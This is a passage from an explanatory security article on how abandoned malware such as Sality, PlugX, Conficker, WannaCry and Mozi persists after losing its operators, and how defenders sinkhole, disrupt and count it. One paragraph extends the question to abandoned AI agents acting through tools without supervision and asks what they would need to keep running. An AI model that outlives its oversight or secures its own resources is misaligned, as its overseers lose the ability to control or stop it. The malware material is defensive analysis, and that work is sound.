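# How abandoned malware persists, and whether abandoned AI agents could

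## What abandoned malware is and how it loses its makers

Orphaned malware is malicious software that still runs or spreads after people stop updating and commanding it. One example is a variant of PlugX, a program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. In 2020, the hacking group Mustang Panda gave PlugX the ability to spread on USB flash drives, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. Aimé and Meslay (2024), two researchers at the security firm Sekoia, report in *Unplugging PlugX* that three years later the server that sent commands to this variant no longer responded. They acquired the server's internet address for seven dollars, and infected computers all over the world began connecting to it. The program was still copying itself onto flash drives plugged into those computers.

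### Basic terms

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without help from its operator. The operator is whoever can send commands to infected machines, and need not be the person who wrote the code. WannaCry, a worm from May 2017, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. *WannaCry Aftershock*, which Mackenzie wrote for the security firm Sophos, describes its simple method of spreading. An infected computer tries other computers on its own network and random addresses across the internet. When it finds a Windows machine with a particular flaw in the file-sharing software, it uses the flaw to install and run a copy there, and the new copy begins the same search.

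A file infector attaches itself to program files and spreads with them. Sality, first seen in 2003, is the main example. Its early version put its own code in front of the host program's code (Falliere 2010, *All-in-One Malware*). Infected programs reach new computers through shared network folders, removable drives and file sharing.

A security patch is a vendor's fix for a flaw in its software. Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months before the outbreak, so the attack worked only on computers whose owners had not installed it. A patch does not remove malware already on a computer, so, as Mackenzie points out, a computer that caught WannaCry before it was patched will go on attacking others. An end-of-life system is a device or operating system for which the vendor no longer issues security updates. Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 were end-of-life by 2017,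 but Microsoft made an exception and released a patch for them during the outbreak.

Many worms and file infectors also build a botnet, a set of infected machines that can receive commands from one operator. The commands travel over a command channel, which for the PlugX worm was a fixed internet address. Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in 2008, used domain names. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, explains that every infected machine computed a list of 250 names each day. The worm's makers computed the same list and needed to register only a few of the names for the machines to find them. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the machines pass orders and files to one another and have no central meeting place. Each Sality machine kept a list of other publicly reachable infected machines and checked every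 40 minutes whether they still answered, according to *Peer Pressure* (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike's account of how it broke up the network.

A sinkhole is a defender's server that receives traffic meant for the malware's operator. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, described how he set up sinkholes in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He looked for control domains that were unregistered or had expired, pointed them at his own server and recorded which machines connected.

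Whether the owner of a sinkhole can also give orders depends on the malware. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *Conficker C Analysis*, a study from the research institute SRI, found that machines infected with Conficker run a downloaded file only if it carries a valid digital signature. Making one takes a secret key that presumably only Conficker's makers hold. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, therefore overstated the danger in expecting Conficker to come under the command of whoever registered its domains. The PlugX worm has no such check, so anyone who obtained the address it contacts could have commanded it.

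### Three meanings of "abandoned"

Writers may call malware dead, headless or abandoned because its author has stopped changing the code, because its operator has lost or dropped the command channel, or because it has stopped spreading. Each of these has occurred without the other two, though writers often treat them as one condition.

Sality's operator remained active for years but left its spreading code and network protocol unchanged. CrowdStrike says this lasted 20 years, which looks like an overestimate because *Sality* (Kleissner, 2015) dates the peer-to-peer design to 2008 and the two surviving networks to 2009 and 2010. The operator had a technical reason to leave the code alone, since a new version would have competed with the old one for the same program files and split the botnet. The operator kept sending new malicious programs through the old network until defenders cut the connection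 on 31 August 2026, and throughout that time the infection renewed itself without the operator's effort.

In February 2009 Conficker's operators had lost most of their command channel because defenders were blocking the domain names that the first two versions generated. The worm was still spreading as infected machines scanned for new victims, and its authors were preparing a new version that, by SRI's estimate, left as little as 15% of the previous code untouched. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) records that the operators still managed to register some domains before defenders reached them, and Porras and colleagues believe that the new version reached infected machines mainly through those domains.

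That new version, which SRI called Conficker C and Microsoft called Conficker D, went only onto machines that an earlier version had already infected. Anyone who counted this version's new victims in March 2009 would have thought Conficker was finished, but its makers were rebuilding it and could have restored the missing attack code with a single upload. Piscitello lists network attacks, shared folders and removable drives among this version's ways of spreading, but SRI and Microsoft (2009) both say it does not attack new systems. Their technical analyses are the better guide, and Piscitello himself remarks that the version labels become confusing at this point.

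Malware is orphaned when its makers no longer change it and nobody commands it, whether or not it still spreads. Orphaned malware can still be dangerous. Whoever holds the PlugX address, or can intercept the traffic to it, can use the botnet again, which is why the summary of Aimé and Meslay's talk puts the word "dead" in quotation marks.

### Four ways of losing the makers

Defenders cut Conficker off from its makers by taking over its command channel. At first a single small company, Support Intelligence, registered about 500 of the worm's domain names a day at its own expense. In February 2009 Microsoft, ICANN, the companies that run the large domain registries and a number of security firms took over the work, forming what became the Conficker Working Group. The worm's makers responded with the version just described, which generated 50,000 names a day under 110 top-level domains (endings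 such as .uk or .fr), though each infected machine tried only 500 of them. The defenders now had to block nearly all of these names, because the makers needed only one to get through. According to the Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010), its members had less than three weeks to organise this with over 100 countries, and they regard keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet as their biggest success.

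The blocking explains only part of the outcome. The new version also contained a peer-to-peer channel, which defenders could not close by registering domains. In April 2009 infected machines downloaded other malware and a fake antivirus program. A year later Prince (2010), in *Conficker*, reported the view of Mikko Hypponen, of the security firm F-Secure, that Conficker had become a "headless botnet" whose owners had done nothing visible for 12 months, though it was still infecting computers. Defenders had made control harder, but the owners also seem to have given up the peer-to-peer channel, which was still open to them, for reasons they never disclosed.

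A kill switch, a condition that makes malware stop, ended the WannaCry outbreak. The program attacked only if it got no response from a particular domain, which was unregistered. On 12 May 2017 Hutchins ran a sample, saw it look up the domain and registered the name as a matter of routine, without knowing that this would stop the malware. A colleague at first told him that the registration had triggered the encryption of everyone's files. Hutchins then ran the sample again and nothing happened, but when he blocked its access to the domain, it encrypted his test machine.

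Why the makers included this check is uncertain. Some laboratory systems answer every domain lookup so that malware will behave as if it were online, and MalwareTech suggests that the check was a clumsy attempt to detect them. Mackenzie finds this the likelier explanation but does not exclude a deliberate off switch. Either way, the domain stopped one program, and its makers could still remove the check and try again, as Hutchins warned at the time. Copies without a working check did appear, but somebody had made them by altering the finished program file instead of rebuilding it from the source code, which suggests that the original makers were not involved. By 2019 the original makers were no longer watching for ransom payments, so they too had abandoned their malware, and the kill switch alone does not explain why.

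The PlugX worm's control server went offline with no known intervention by defenders. The operator may have dropped it on purpose or let it lapse. Aimé and Meslay could not establish how long it had been running, and they list the worm's real purpose among their unanswered questions. They also know of three other control servers for related variants, whose status they had not determined. They documented the loss of one address, which is weaker evidence of abandonment than a farewell message from the operator would be.

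An update from someone with the authority to send it shut down Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers, cameras and similar devices. Mozi's activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. On WeLiveSecurity, the security firm ESET's blog, researchers traced the collapse to a control message instructing infected devices to download a replacement for Mozi. The replacement stopped the original process, took its place on the device so that it would survive a restart, and blocked several ways into the device. In Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*, one of the researchers explained that the replacement had none of Mozi's networking functions. The article adds that a small fraction of the bots kept working.

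The message was signed with the correct private keys, so ESET suggests that the sender was either the creators or Chinese police who forced them to cooperate. The Record reports that China arrested the creators in 2021, and the botnet was still active two years later. An arrest is therefore poor evidence that a botnet has stopped working or that nobody can control it.

### The main families

Network worms are older than any of these four cases. *Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) calls 2003 and 2004, the years of Blaster and Sasser, the big years for network worms. Both worms broke into Windows machines through the same general kind of memory error that Conficker later used. The table covers the families with a documented change of control. Its account of how Conficker spreads follows Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Win32/Conficker worm*.

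| Family | First appeared | How it spreads | Who last controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | 2003 | Attaches itself to program files, which travel on shared folders, removable drives and file-sharing services | A criminal operator, until CrowdStrike and its partners cut the channel in August 2026 |
| Conficker | 2008 | Windows network flaw, shared folders, AutoPlay on removable drives; SRI's version C only updates machines already infected | Its unidentified authors; defenders have blocked its domains since 2009 |
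| PlugX worm | 2020 (PlugX itself: 2008) | Copies itself onto USB flash drives | Operators linked to Mustang Panda; Sekoia took over one address in September 2023 |
| WannaCry | 2017 | Flaw in Windows file sharing, across local networks and the internet | Its original makers; defenders hold the kill-switch domain |
| Mozi | 2019 | Weak or default passwords and unpatched flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices | Whoever held the signing keys in August 2023: the creators, or police acting through them |

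### What one has to find out

The first question in any particular case is whether someone still controls the malware, because an operator who has gone quiet can reverse a decline that looked permanent. The second is how many machines remain infected. This is hard to establish from a sinkhole's log, which records internet addresses, because one machine may use several. The third is how fast the infection is dying out, which requires a usable series of counts. The last is whether the malware is still spreading, because an infected population that loses old machines and gains new ones may look the same from outside as one that nobody is cleaning up.

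The answers so far describe how an infection behaves. To explain that behavior, we need to know which machines keep the infection alive and which traits let the malware last when similar programs vanished. We also need to know what harm it can still do, either on its own or under the control of someone who takes over its command channel. The same questions apply to an abandoned AI agent, which is an AI model that keeps acting through tools after the people who started it have stopped supervising it. For an agent, we must also ask what it would need to keep running, since somebody has to supply its computing power.

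## Checking whether anyone is still in control

Investigators rarely see a botnet's operator, so they infer the operator's presence from what reaches the infected machines. They can check who holds the command channel, whether new signed commands or files appear, whether the program changes, and whether money still flows. Any of these signs can mislead. Sality is a good test case because it looks obsolete. Its newest network dates from 2010, and by 2015 almost any antivirus program could remove the malware, according to Kleissner. But its operator kept sending infected machines programs to install until 31 August 2026.

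### Who holds the command channel

When malware contacts a single server, an investigator can look up who owns the address and check whether anything answers there. This was enough to show that the PlugX worm's server was gone. The check is much less informative when infected machines can try many addresses. Necurs, a botnet that defenders have since disrupted, used domain names under 43 top-level domains. *Has the sun set on the Necurs botnet*, by the non-profit Shadowserver, lists 186,399 names under .ac alone. A defender could register half of those and receive a lot of traffic, but the operator could still reach the machines through the remaining names.

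Sality's channel has two layers. Infected machines pass one another a short list of web addresses, then download and run whatever programs are stored there. The addresses usually belong to ordinary websites that the operator has broken into. Kleissner checked who controlled the ten addresses on one such list. Criminals still controlled five, three had expired or were parked, one did not exist, and one led to a sinkhole that Kleissner's own firm ran. Someone with only the data from that sinkhole might have wrongly concluded that the operator had lost the channel.

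Kleissner's tracking service used domain sinkholes to detect 80% of the Sality infections it recorded in September 2015, and the peer-to-peer network to detect the other 20%. But the peer-to-peer network mattered far more for checking whether anyone was still in control, because the operator used it to send out new addresses when old ones stopped working.

An old sample of the malware can mislead in a similar way. Falliere's *Sality: Story of a Peer-to-Peer Viral Network* (2011), a study for the security firm Symantec, describes a 2006 version that contacted fixed control servers. By 2011 the operator had been using the peer-to-peer network for about three years, and one of the old servers was a sinkhole. Anyone who ran the 2006 version then would have thought the operator was gone. Silence on one route is weak evidence of abandonment until the investigator knows what other routes exist.

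### Whether new signed commands or files appear

Sality's list of web addresses, which Falliere calls a URL pack, carries a number and a digital signature. When one infected machine contacts another, it sends the number of the pack it holds. If the numbers differ, the machine with the higher number sends its pack to the other. Before installing a pack, the virus checks the signature against a key it stores, and it rejects any pack whose number is not higher than that of the one it already has. A researcher can connect a computer that follows the same protocol and record the highest number in circulation. If that number goes up, somebody with the secret key has issued a new pack.

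Falliere recorded pack 147 on the larger of Sality's two networks on 14 April 2011, and Kleissner found pack 240 there, dated 24 August 2015. That is a little under two new packs a month. CrowdStrike reports the numbers on the two networks in 2026 as 25202 and 31010. At the earlier pace the larger network would not yet have reached 500, and nobody has explained the jump. The program only requires each number to be higher than the last, so the operator could have skipped thousands. A rising number is therefore good evidence of new commands, but not a reliable count of them.

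A valid signature is much weaker evidence of continued control than a rising number. A machine that has been off for years still holds the pack it had, and will offer it to other machines when somebody turns it on again. An investigator who joins the network for a day and finds a properly signed command therefore learns only that someone issued it at some point.

An investigator who watches only the pack number can also miss real activity. On the larger network, the signature covers the list of addresses but not the programs stored there. The operator could put a new program at an old address, and every machine that downloaded it would run it, without any change in the pack number. But a new program at an old address doesn't prove that the operator is active, because it may come from an outsider who has taken over the website. The malware's authors closed this gap in the smaller network by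 signing the programs too. Machines in that network can also pass programs directly to one another, in packs with a separate series of numbers, so an investigator has to follow both series.

Even a new, correctly signed command shows only which key signed it, not who used the key. Falliere suggests that Sality's authors may have abandoned the second version of their network because its secret key had leaked. Police can also obtain keys, as they may have done with Mozi.

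Careless mistakes are also poor evidence that a network has been abandoned. Kleissner looked at the last two packs on the smaller network and found that each contained a web address that could not work, in one case because it ended in .ds, a top-level domain that does not exist. He could not explain either address. Each pack also contained a numerical address, and the operator was still active eleven years later.

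### Whether the program changes

Sality looks most thoroughly dead on this check. Its first versions, from 2003, contained a program that recorded keystrokes and collected stored passwords, which it emailed to the author through Russian mail servers. The virus and this payload (the part that does the harm) were a single piece of code, so the author had to release a new virus to make the malware do something new. At that stage, the age of the code was therefore a fair guide to whether anybody was still working on it.

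Between 2004 and 2008 the authors separated the two. The virus now did the spreading and fetched its payloads from web addresses written into its code. If defenders blocked those addresses, a newly infected machine was useless to the operator, so around 2008 the authors added the peer-to-peer network. A third version of the network followed in 2009 and a fourth in late 2010, after which development of the virus stopped.

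The payloads kept changing. Those Falliere lists for the year before July 2011 sent spam, relayed other people's traffic, stole passwords and infected websites. In February 2011 the operators sent out one that made the infected machines work together to search for internet telephone accounts and guess their passwords. The operators could do all this without changing the virus. An analyst who compared a copy from 2011 with one from 2026 could have found the same spreading code and protocol, and would have learned nothing about what the operators had done in between.

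Replacing the virus would also have been hard. Most malware sits in one or two files of its own, which an operator can overwrite by sending a command. Sality's copies sit inside other programs' files on every drive it has reached, including flash drives that are no longer plugged in. A new version might replace the copy running in memory, but an old one would start again as soon as someone ran one of those programs.

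Each of those files also contains the key for checking commands. A version with a new key is in effect a new botnet, and although two versions of Sality can be present on one computer, they cannot run at the same time. The fourth version of the network suggests how hard it is to move machines to a new botnet. It was better than the third in every technical respect that Falliere examined, but the operator ended up running both, and in September 2015, almost five years after the fourth version's release, Kleissner still found more than three times as many machines on the third.

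Probably the most common mistake in judging such cases is to take old code as proof that the operator is gone. The operator may still be there and have had no need to change it. New code can also mislead, by suggesting that the original operator is still active. The altered copies of WannaCry, for example, came from somebody other than its makers.

### Whether money still flows

For roughly the last eight years of the botnet, Sality's main payload was a program CrowdStrike calls EggJagger. It watches the clipboard, the part of memory that holds whatever the user has just copied. People sending cryptocurrency usually copy and paste the recipient's wallet address because it is long. When EggJagger finds such an address on the clipboard, it can replace it with one belonging to the operator. If the user doesn't notice before confirming the payment, the money goes to the operator and generally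 cannot be recovered.

CrowdStrike estimates that at least 12.1 million rubles was stolen this way. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* gives the company's figure as at least $150,000, or about $19,000 a year. Other payloads may have brought in more.

This income alone is weaker evidence of an active operator than it seems, because EggJagger needs no orders once it is installed. If the operator had died in 2020, the infected machines would have kept swapping addresses, and payments would have kept arriving in a wallet that nobody opened. Stronger evidence would be someone moving the money out, or new versions of the program appearing with new wallet addresses. A lack of visible income is no better as evidence that the operator has gone, because spies do not need their malware to make money, and criminals can sell spam or access to infected machines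 without leaving a public record of payment.

The denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send traffic to one target to overwhelm it, are harder to explain without someone still in control. CrowdStrike reports that Sality took part in such attacks in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Somebody had to choose the targets and give the machines a program or an instruction for attacking them, which unattended clipboard-stealing malware would not do.

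Kleissner also suspected the operator of four earlier attacks on his own tracking service, which took place between November 2014 and June 2015 and reached 120 gigabits per second. He argued that in each attack, the only machine using TCP, one of the internet's two main transport protocols, was known to be infected with Sality. This is weak evidence, since a computer infected with Sality may well have other malware too, and Kleissner himself calls the link alleged. But if he was right, the operator was paying attention to the people watching the botnet.

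The same checks give different results for other malware families. Conficker's owners did nothing visible for a year, even though a peer-to-peer channel was still open to them. The PlugX worm's operator let strangers acquire the address the worm contacts. Whoever held Mozi's keys used them to shut the botnet down, so they probably didn't plan to use it again.

### Why the botnet needed so little work

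Owners constantly clean, replace or throw away infected computers, so the operator of malware that cannot copy itself has to keep finding new victims, for instance by sending infected emails or paying other criminals for access. Sality's operator did not have to do this because the virus spreads by itself. It looks for program files to infect on every drive and shared folder it can reach. On removable drives, it leaves an infected copy of Windows Calculator or Minesweeper, together with a file intended to start that copy automatically when someone plugs the drive in.

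The virus also gives newly infected machines a way to find the botnet. Whenever it infects a file, it puts its current list of other infected machines, up to 1,000 of them, into that file, as Falliere describes. If someone copies the file to another computer and opens it, the new machine gets the latest URL pack from one of the machines on the list and downloads the current payload, without anyone having to register it or even know that it exists.

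The operator's remaining work was mostly to keep some hacked websites supplied with a payload and occasionally sign a new list of addresses, which the machines then distributed among themselves. Kleissner was struck that the servers had no control panel, only the program file. The light workload also helps explain the modest income. According to The Record, CrowdStrike considers it enough to support a single criminal with very low costs.

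There may have been more than one operator. Kleissner found three nicknames in the emails that early versions of the virus sent, and The Record also describes a group, which CrowdStrike places in Bashkortostan, Russia. But by the end one person could have done the work, and an operator with so little to do leaves few traces.

### How defenders cut the operator off

Europol, the EU's police agency, had helped find and remove Sality's servers in various countries since 2017, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). But as long as the peer-to-peer network worked, the operator could replace them with a new signed list. Defenders could not send their own list because they did not have the secret key. They could still change which machines each infected computer communicated with, because that part of the protocol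 needs no signature.

Each machine scores the others on its list. A machine that answers correctly gains a point, and one that fails to answer loses one and eventually drops off the list. To fill the gaps, the program requests new addresses from the machines it already knows, one at a time. In 2011 Falliere considered whether someone could ruin the network by feeding it false addresses, and thought a single impostor could do little harm. A false address could displace an existing one only if the existing one had a negative score, and machines passed on only the addresses of machines that had answered them well. He mentioned using a group of impostors but did not pursue the idea.

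CrowdStrike attacked the lists fifteen years later. Root.cz's Czech security column, *Postřehy z bezpečnosti*, explains that Sality machines cannot check whether another participant is really an infected computer. Defenders could therefore join with their own computers, which followed the protocol. The defenders' sinkholes gradually replaced the genuine entries on the lists. Eventually the infected machines were in contact only with sinkholes, so no new command could reach them. CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner told Reuters that it was the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out.

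A machine that cannot receive a new list of web addresses can still download from the old one, so the operator could have left new payloads at those addresses if authorities had not also acted against the domains. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American agencies seized domains linked to Sality in the United States, while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe.

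Sality became orphaned on 31 August 2026, about 23 years after it first appeared. CrowdStrike had cut off more than 15,000 machines, but they were still infected, because the operation changed their contact lists without removing the virus from their program files or stopping any payload already running. EggJagger can keep replacing wallet addresses on these machines, and if it does, stolen money will still reach the attackers' wallets even though nobody controls the botnet.

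Defenders had no easy way to clean the machines remotely. Kleissner pointed out in 2015 that a command to remove the virus would need the operator's key. He saw an alternative in placing a disinfection program at the web addresses the machines were already using, but this would have meant taking over other people's websites. Shadowserver is instead working with internet providers and national response teams to find and warn the owners of infected machines. Even then, cleaning is laborious, since a single overlooked program can start the infection again.

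It is unclear whether the virus still spreads. Falliere found that it stops infecting files when its contact list is empty, since a new victim would then be unable to join the network. But the defenders put sinkholes into the lists, so the lists are not empty. If the program treats sinkholes as ordinary contacts, it may still be infecting files. Files infected before the takedown complicate the question further, because they contain contact lists from that time.

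The operator is also still at large. The authorities announced no arrests and have not publicly identified anyone, and The Record says it is unclear whether the operator will try to rebuild the botnet. Whoever holds the signing keys can still produce a pack that any Sality machine would accept if it received it, so the first check, on who holds the channel, needs repeating for as long as the sinkholes run. Neither CrowdStrike nor Shadowserver appears to have published a count of the machines reaching the sinkholes since the takedown, so it is too early to say whether Sality is declining without its operator.

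## Counting the machines that remain infected

The owner of an infected computer usually doesn't know about the infection, so investigators have to count the traces that malware leaves rather than the machines themselves. They can log connections at a sinkhole, crawl a peer-to-peer network, watch a range of unused internet addresses for scans, or add up reports from antivirus programs. The results can differ greatly. For the PlugX worm, a single sinkhole gave a figure of 2.5 million over six months and about 100,000 on a typical day.

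### What each instrument counts

A sinkhole works best when defenders hold the whole command channel, as they very nearly did with Conficker. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed logs from the Conficker sinkhole from February 2009 to September 2014. They believe the logs captured most of the machines infected with Conficker worldwide. The logs missed machines behind firewalls that blocked the outgoing connection, and some holders of sinkholed domains never handed over their logs. A sinkhole may also receive visits from search engines and curious researchers. To exclude these visits, Aimé and Meslay checked each request for the headers that PlugX sends.

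A researcher crawls a peer-to-peer network by asking one infected machine for the addresses of others, then asking those machines the same question until no new addresses turn up. This finds only machines that accept connections from outside. Many do not, because they sit behind a firewall or a router that uses network address translation (NAT) to let several devices share one public address. According to CrowdStrike, most machines infected with Sality are in this position, so a crawl would miss most of the botnet. These machines still make outgoing connections, so a researcher who joins the network can wait for them to connect. A crawl can also overcount, because it may include other researchers' computers posing as infected machines.

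A range of unused addresses, often called a network telescope, should receive almost no legitimate traffic. Most of what arrives comes from programs trying addresses at random, as Conficker did when Aben watched it through the telescope in San Diego. A larger telescope receives more of this traffic. Suppose one covers 65,536 addresses, which is one in every 65,536 of the roughly 4.3 billion that IPv4, the older internet protocol, allows. An infected machine that tries ten random addresses a second will hit the telescope about once every two hours, so observers have a 42% chance of seeing it in any one hour and are almost certain to see it in a full day. Observers will never see the PlugX worm, which spreads on flash drives, or any other malware that doesn't scan the internet. They may also confuse two worms that look for the same flaw.

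Antivirus companies count detections rather than infected computers. If someone plugs an infected flash drive into a protected computer ten times, the antivirus program may report ten detections, even though it blocked the malware each time. Many WannaCry detections are likewise failed attacks. Detections can also understate an infection, because a company receives reports only from computers that run its product. Conficker disabled popular antivirus programs and blocked access to security websites, so the computers it infected were among the least likely to report it. In June 2014 the security firm ESET ranked Conficker sixth among the world's botnets, as Asghari and colleagues note, but a ranking doesn't show how many computers were infected.

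### The PlugX worm and its 2.5 million addresses

The security firm Sophos noticed the worm through outbreaks in places far apart. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos, 2023) traces a new variant from Papua New Guinea in August 2022 to Ghana in January 2023, with further infections in Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. The samples all contacted the same internet address.

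On an infected flash drive, the worm moves the user's files into a new folder and leaves a shortcut that carries the drive's name. Clicking the shortcut opens a window with the expected files and installs the worm in the background. The worm then checks every 30 seconds for another drive to infect, according to SecurityWeek. It also copies certain files from the computer to a hidden folder on the drive, which lets it carry documents out of computers that have no internet connection.

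Sekoia thinks this way of spreading may have taken the worm well beyond what its operators could manage, and that they probably gave up the server for that reason. On 21 September 2023 Aimé and Meslay took over the address for seven dollars, set up a simple web server, and were soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. The Record reports that they had expected a few thousand victims, as on Sekoia's other sinkholes.

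After six months they had recorded more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries, but they saw only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. Their slides describe the network as "essentially a small botnet". SecurityWeek reported both numbers, but in one passage it described the 2.5 million addresses as infected hosts.

Most of the difference probably comes from address churn. An internet provider assigns each customer an address and may replace it after anywhere from a day to several months. The worm sends nothing that identifies the computer it runs on, so when a machine reconnects from a new address, the sinkhole counts it as a new machine.

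A sinkhole count of 2.5 million addresses could have come from fewer than 100,000 machines. Suppose N machines are always connected, each gets a new address every d days, and no address is ever used twice. Over T days, a sinkhole will record about N × (1 + T/d) addresses. With 95,000 machines and 183 days, the total reaches 2.5 million if each machine changes its address about once a week. In reality, some machines keep their address for months, and others are cleaned or newly infected during the period, so this calculation does not measure the number of machines infected with PlugX.

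SecurityWeek reports that the worm was still spreading at an average of 20,000 infections a day, but these are more likely to be new addresses, many of which belonged to machines that had been infected for years. At that rate, there would be about 3.7 million infections over six months, well above the total number of addresses that Sekoia saw.

Counting requests would be even less accurate than counting addresses. The worm keeps sending requests for as long as the computer is on, so a large number of them may come from rather few machines. At 1,000 a second, the server would receive about 86 million requests in a day, or roughly 900 for each address.

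Shared addresses lower the count. If thirty infected computers in an office reach the internet through one router, the sinkhole records one address. The daily count also leaves out computers that were switched off that day and those with no internet connection, which the worm can still infect from a flash drive. It covers only one of the four known control servers for this family of variants. The daily figure is still a much better guide to the number of infected machines than the six-month total, but the true number could be higher or lower.

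### Counts from the PlugX cleanup

The American figures for PlugX have a similar gap. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, sworn in December 2024, an FBI agent stated that at least 45,000 addresses in the United States had contacted the server since September 2023. From August 2024 to 3 January 2025, the FBI worked with French police to send infected American machines the worm's own self-delete command. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* puts the number cleaned at approximately 4,258 "computers and networks".

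The FBI's share of infected machines reached can't be calculated by dividing its count of 4,258 by the 45,000 addresses, which gives about a tenth. The addresses built up over about 15 months, and one computer could appear many times in that period. The cleanup lasted just over four months, and some owners must have replaced their computers before it began. The phrase "computers and networks" suggests that the 4,258 is also partly a count of addresses, and the agent wrote in the affidavit that the command went to thousands of unique addresses. In mid-December, the FBI still believed that numerous American computers were infected.

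Sekoia also built a website where other governments could order the cleaning of machines in their own countries, and ten did. *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that they sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses, or almost eleven per address. Several machines may have shared an address, or one machine may have needed cleaning repeatedly, so the number of commands is not a count of cleaned machines. The campaign mostly used the self-delete command, which leaves flash drives infected, so a user could bring the worm back by plugging in the same drive.

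Senki's *PlugX Infections*, a page that encourages network owners to sign up for Shadowserver's reports, gives a much lower estimate of about 9,000 devices still running this version. The page gives neither a date nor a method for the count, so the figure is poor evidence of any decline. It would mean a fall of around 90% if Senki counted after the cleanup and in the same way as Sekoia's daily count.

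### Why the Delft researchers counted by the hour

Conficker provides a second measure of churn. Its sinkhole recorded 12 million addresses in six weeks at the end of 2014, and Asghari and colleagues put the number of infected machines at nearly one million at that time. That is about twelve addresses per machine, which by the formula above would mean a new address roughly every four days. The ratio is approximate because the machine count is itself estimated from addresses. The yearly totals, 223 million addresses in 2009 and 120 million in 2013, were almost meaningless as a guide to the number of machines.

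Churn differs between countries because their internet providers reassign addresses at very different rates. A Dutch customer could keep the same address for months, while a German one typically got a new address every 24 hours. The researchers wanted to compare how quickly countries cleaned up, so they could not correct for churn by dividing every total by the same number.

To see how this affected the figures, the researchers counted the distinct addresses from each country in the February 2011 logs over periods from three hours to a week. Both counts climbed quickly at first, as people turned on computers that had been off, and then rose in a straight line, much more steeply for Germany. By the sixth or seventh day almost every infected machine should have appeared at least once, and the number of addresses seen per day was stable. The researchers therefore inferred that the extra addresses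 belonged to machines they had already seen.

Suppose Germany and the Netherlands each have 1,000 infected machines that are always on. Over a week, the German machines, which change address about once a day, will appear under about 8,000 addresses and the Dutch ones under little more than 1,000, so Germany will seem to have nearly eight times as many infected machines. In a single hour, only about one German machine in 24 will change its address, so the counts will be about 1,042 and 1,000.

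The Delft researchers therefore used the average number of distinct addresses per hour. They write that a shorter period decreases the bias, and then that the hourly average eliminates churn. The second claim is slightly too strong, because a 4% difference remains in the example.

This method misses every machine that does not contact the sinkhole in a given hour. Most Conficker machines checked in only about once a day, so the hourly count is far below the number of infected machines. The count can still be used to estimate Conficker's rate of decline, as long as it catches a similar fraction of the machines each year, but it is a poor estimate of how many computers needed cleaning.

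Counting over a shorter period does not correct for shared addresses. Asghari and colleagues found signs that Indian providers commonly put many customers behind one address, and they left India out because they could not correct for this. They also left out Malaysia, where the count dropped and fluctuated for months, most likely because something was blocking the outgoing traffic nationwide. China's count fell steeply near the end of 2010. The researchers found hints that this was due to a move to IPv6, the newer addressing system, because the sinkhole could not detect IPv6 addresses. The Chinese figures alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence of a successful cleanup.

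Failures of the sinkhole caused other sudden drops, usually for a few hours but once for several weeks. Infected machines are very unlikely to disappear together and return in the same numbers soon afterwards. The researchers compared each week's worldwide count with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% of counts furthest from it.

Churn and shared addresses also distort comparisons between two infections. Asghari and colleagues compared six weeks of Conficker addresses with those from the sinkhole of GameoverZeus, a more recent botnet. About 284,000 of the 1.9 million GameoverZeus addresses (15%) also appeared in the Conficker log. The overlap fell to 6% when they compared the lists day by day. Over six weeks, a provider can give one address to several customers, so two computers with different infections may look like one computer with both.

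### Sorting out the Sality figures

Figures in news reports about Sality's takedown range from 15,000 to 11 million. CyberScoop reports that the botnet infected more than 11 million devices during its 23 years. A total over that long a period is probably a count of addresses, in which case churn inflated it. Even a perfect count of machines would include computers thrown away long ago. The figure of one million devices in the Brussels Times headline is the estimate for the botnet's peak.

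CrowdStrike reported more than 15,000 infected machines at the time of the disruption, and The Record used the same number. Smith gives a higher figure, more than 33,000, in *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup*, on the blog of the security firm Gridinsoft. He cites CrowdStrike's report as he read it on 4 September 2026. On 2 September, the figure in that report was still more than 15,000.

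Smith may have seen a revised figure, which could have doubled in a few days for innocent reasons. Some infected computers were surely switched off on 31 August and contacted the sinkholes only when someone next turned them on. If they explain the increase, the larger number is the better estimate of how many computers need cleaning. But churn could also have raised the figure by counting the same machines twice. If 15,000 machines change their addresses every three or four days, they will appear under about 33,000 addresses by 4 September. Unless CrowdStrike explains what the 33,000 refers to, the safer figure for the day of the takedown is more than 15,000.

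### Reading a headline about millions of infections

In a press release quoted by Senki, Paris prosecutors said the PlugX botnet had several million victims worldwide. A reader can check such a claim in five steps.

1. Find out what the investigators counted. The PlugX worm doesn't identify the computer it runs on, so the prosecutors' millions are almost certainly addresses.
2. Find the period. Sekoia needed six months to collect 2.5 million addresses, which gave each machine plenty of time to appear repeatedly.
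3. Look for a count from the same source over a day or an hour. Here it is 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day. If only the long total is available, nobody can turn it into a number of machines without knowing how often their addresses change.
4. Consider which machines the investigators could not see. For PlugX these include computers that share an address, computers without an internet connection, and any that contact one of the other three servers.
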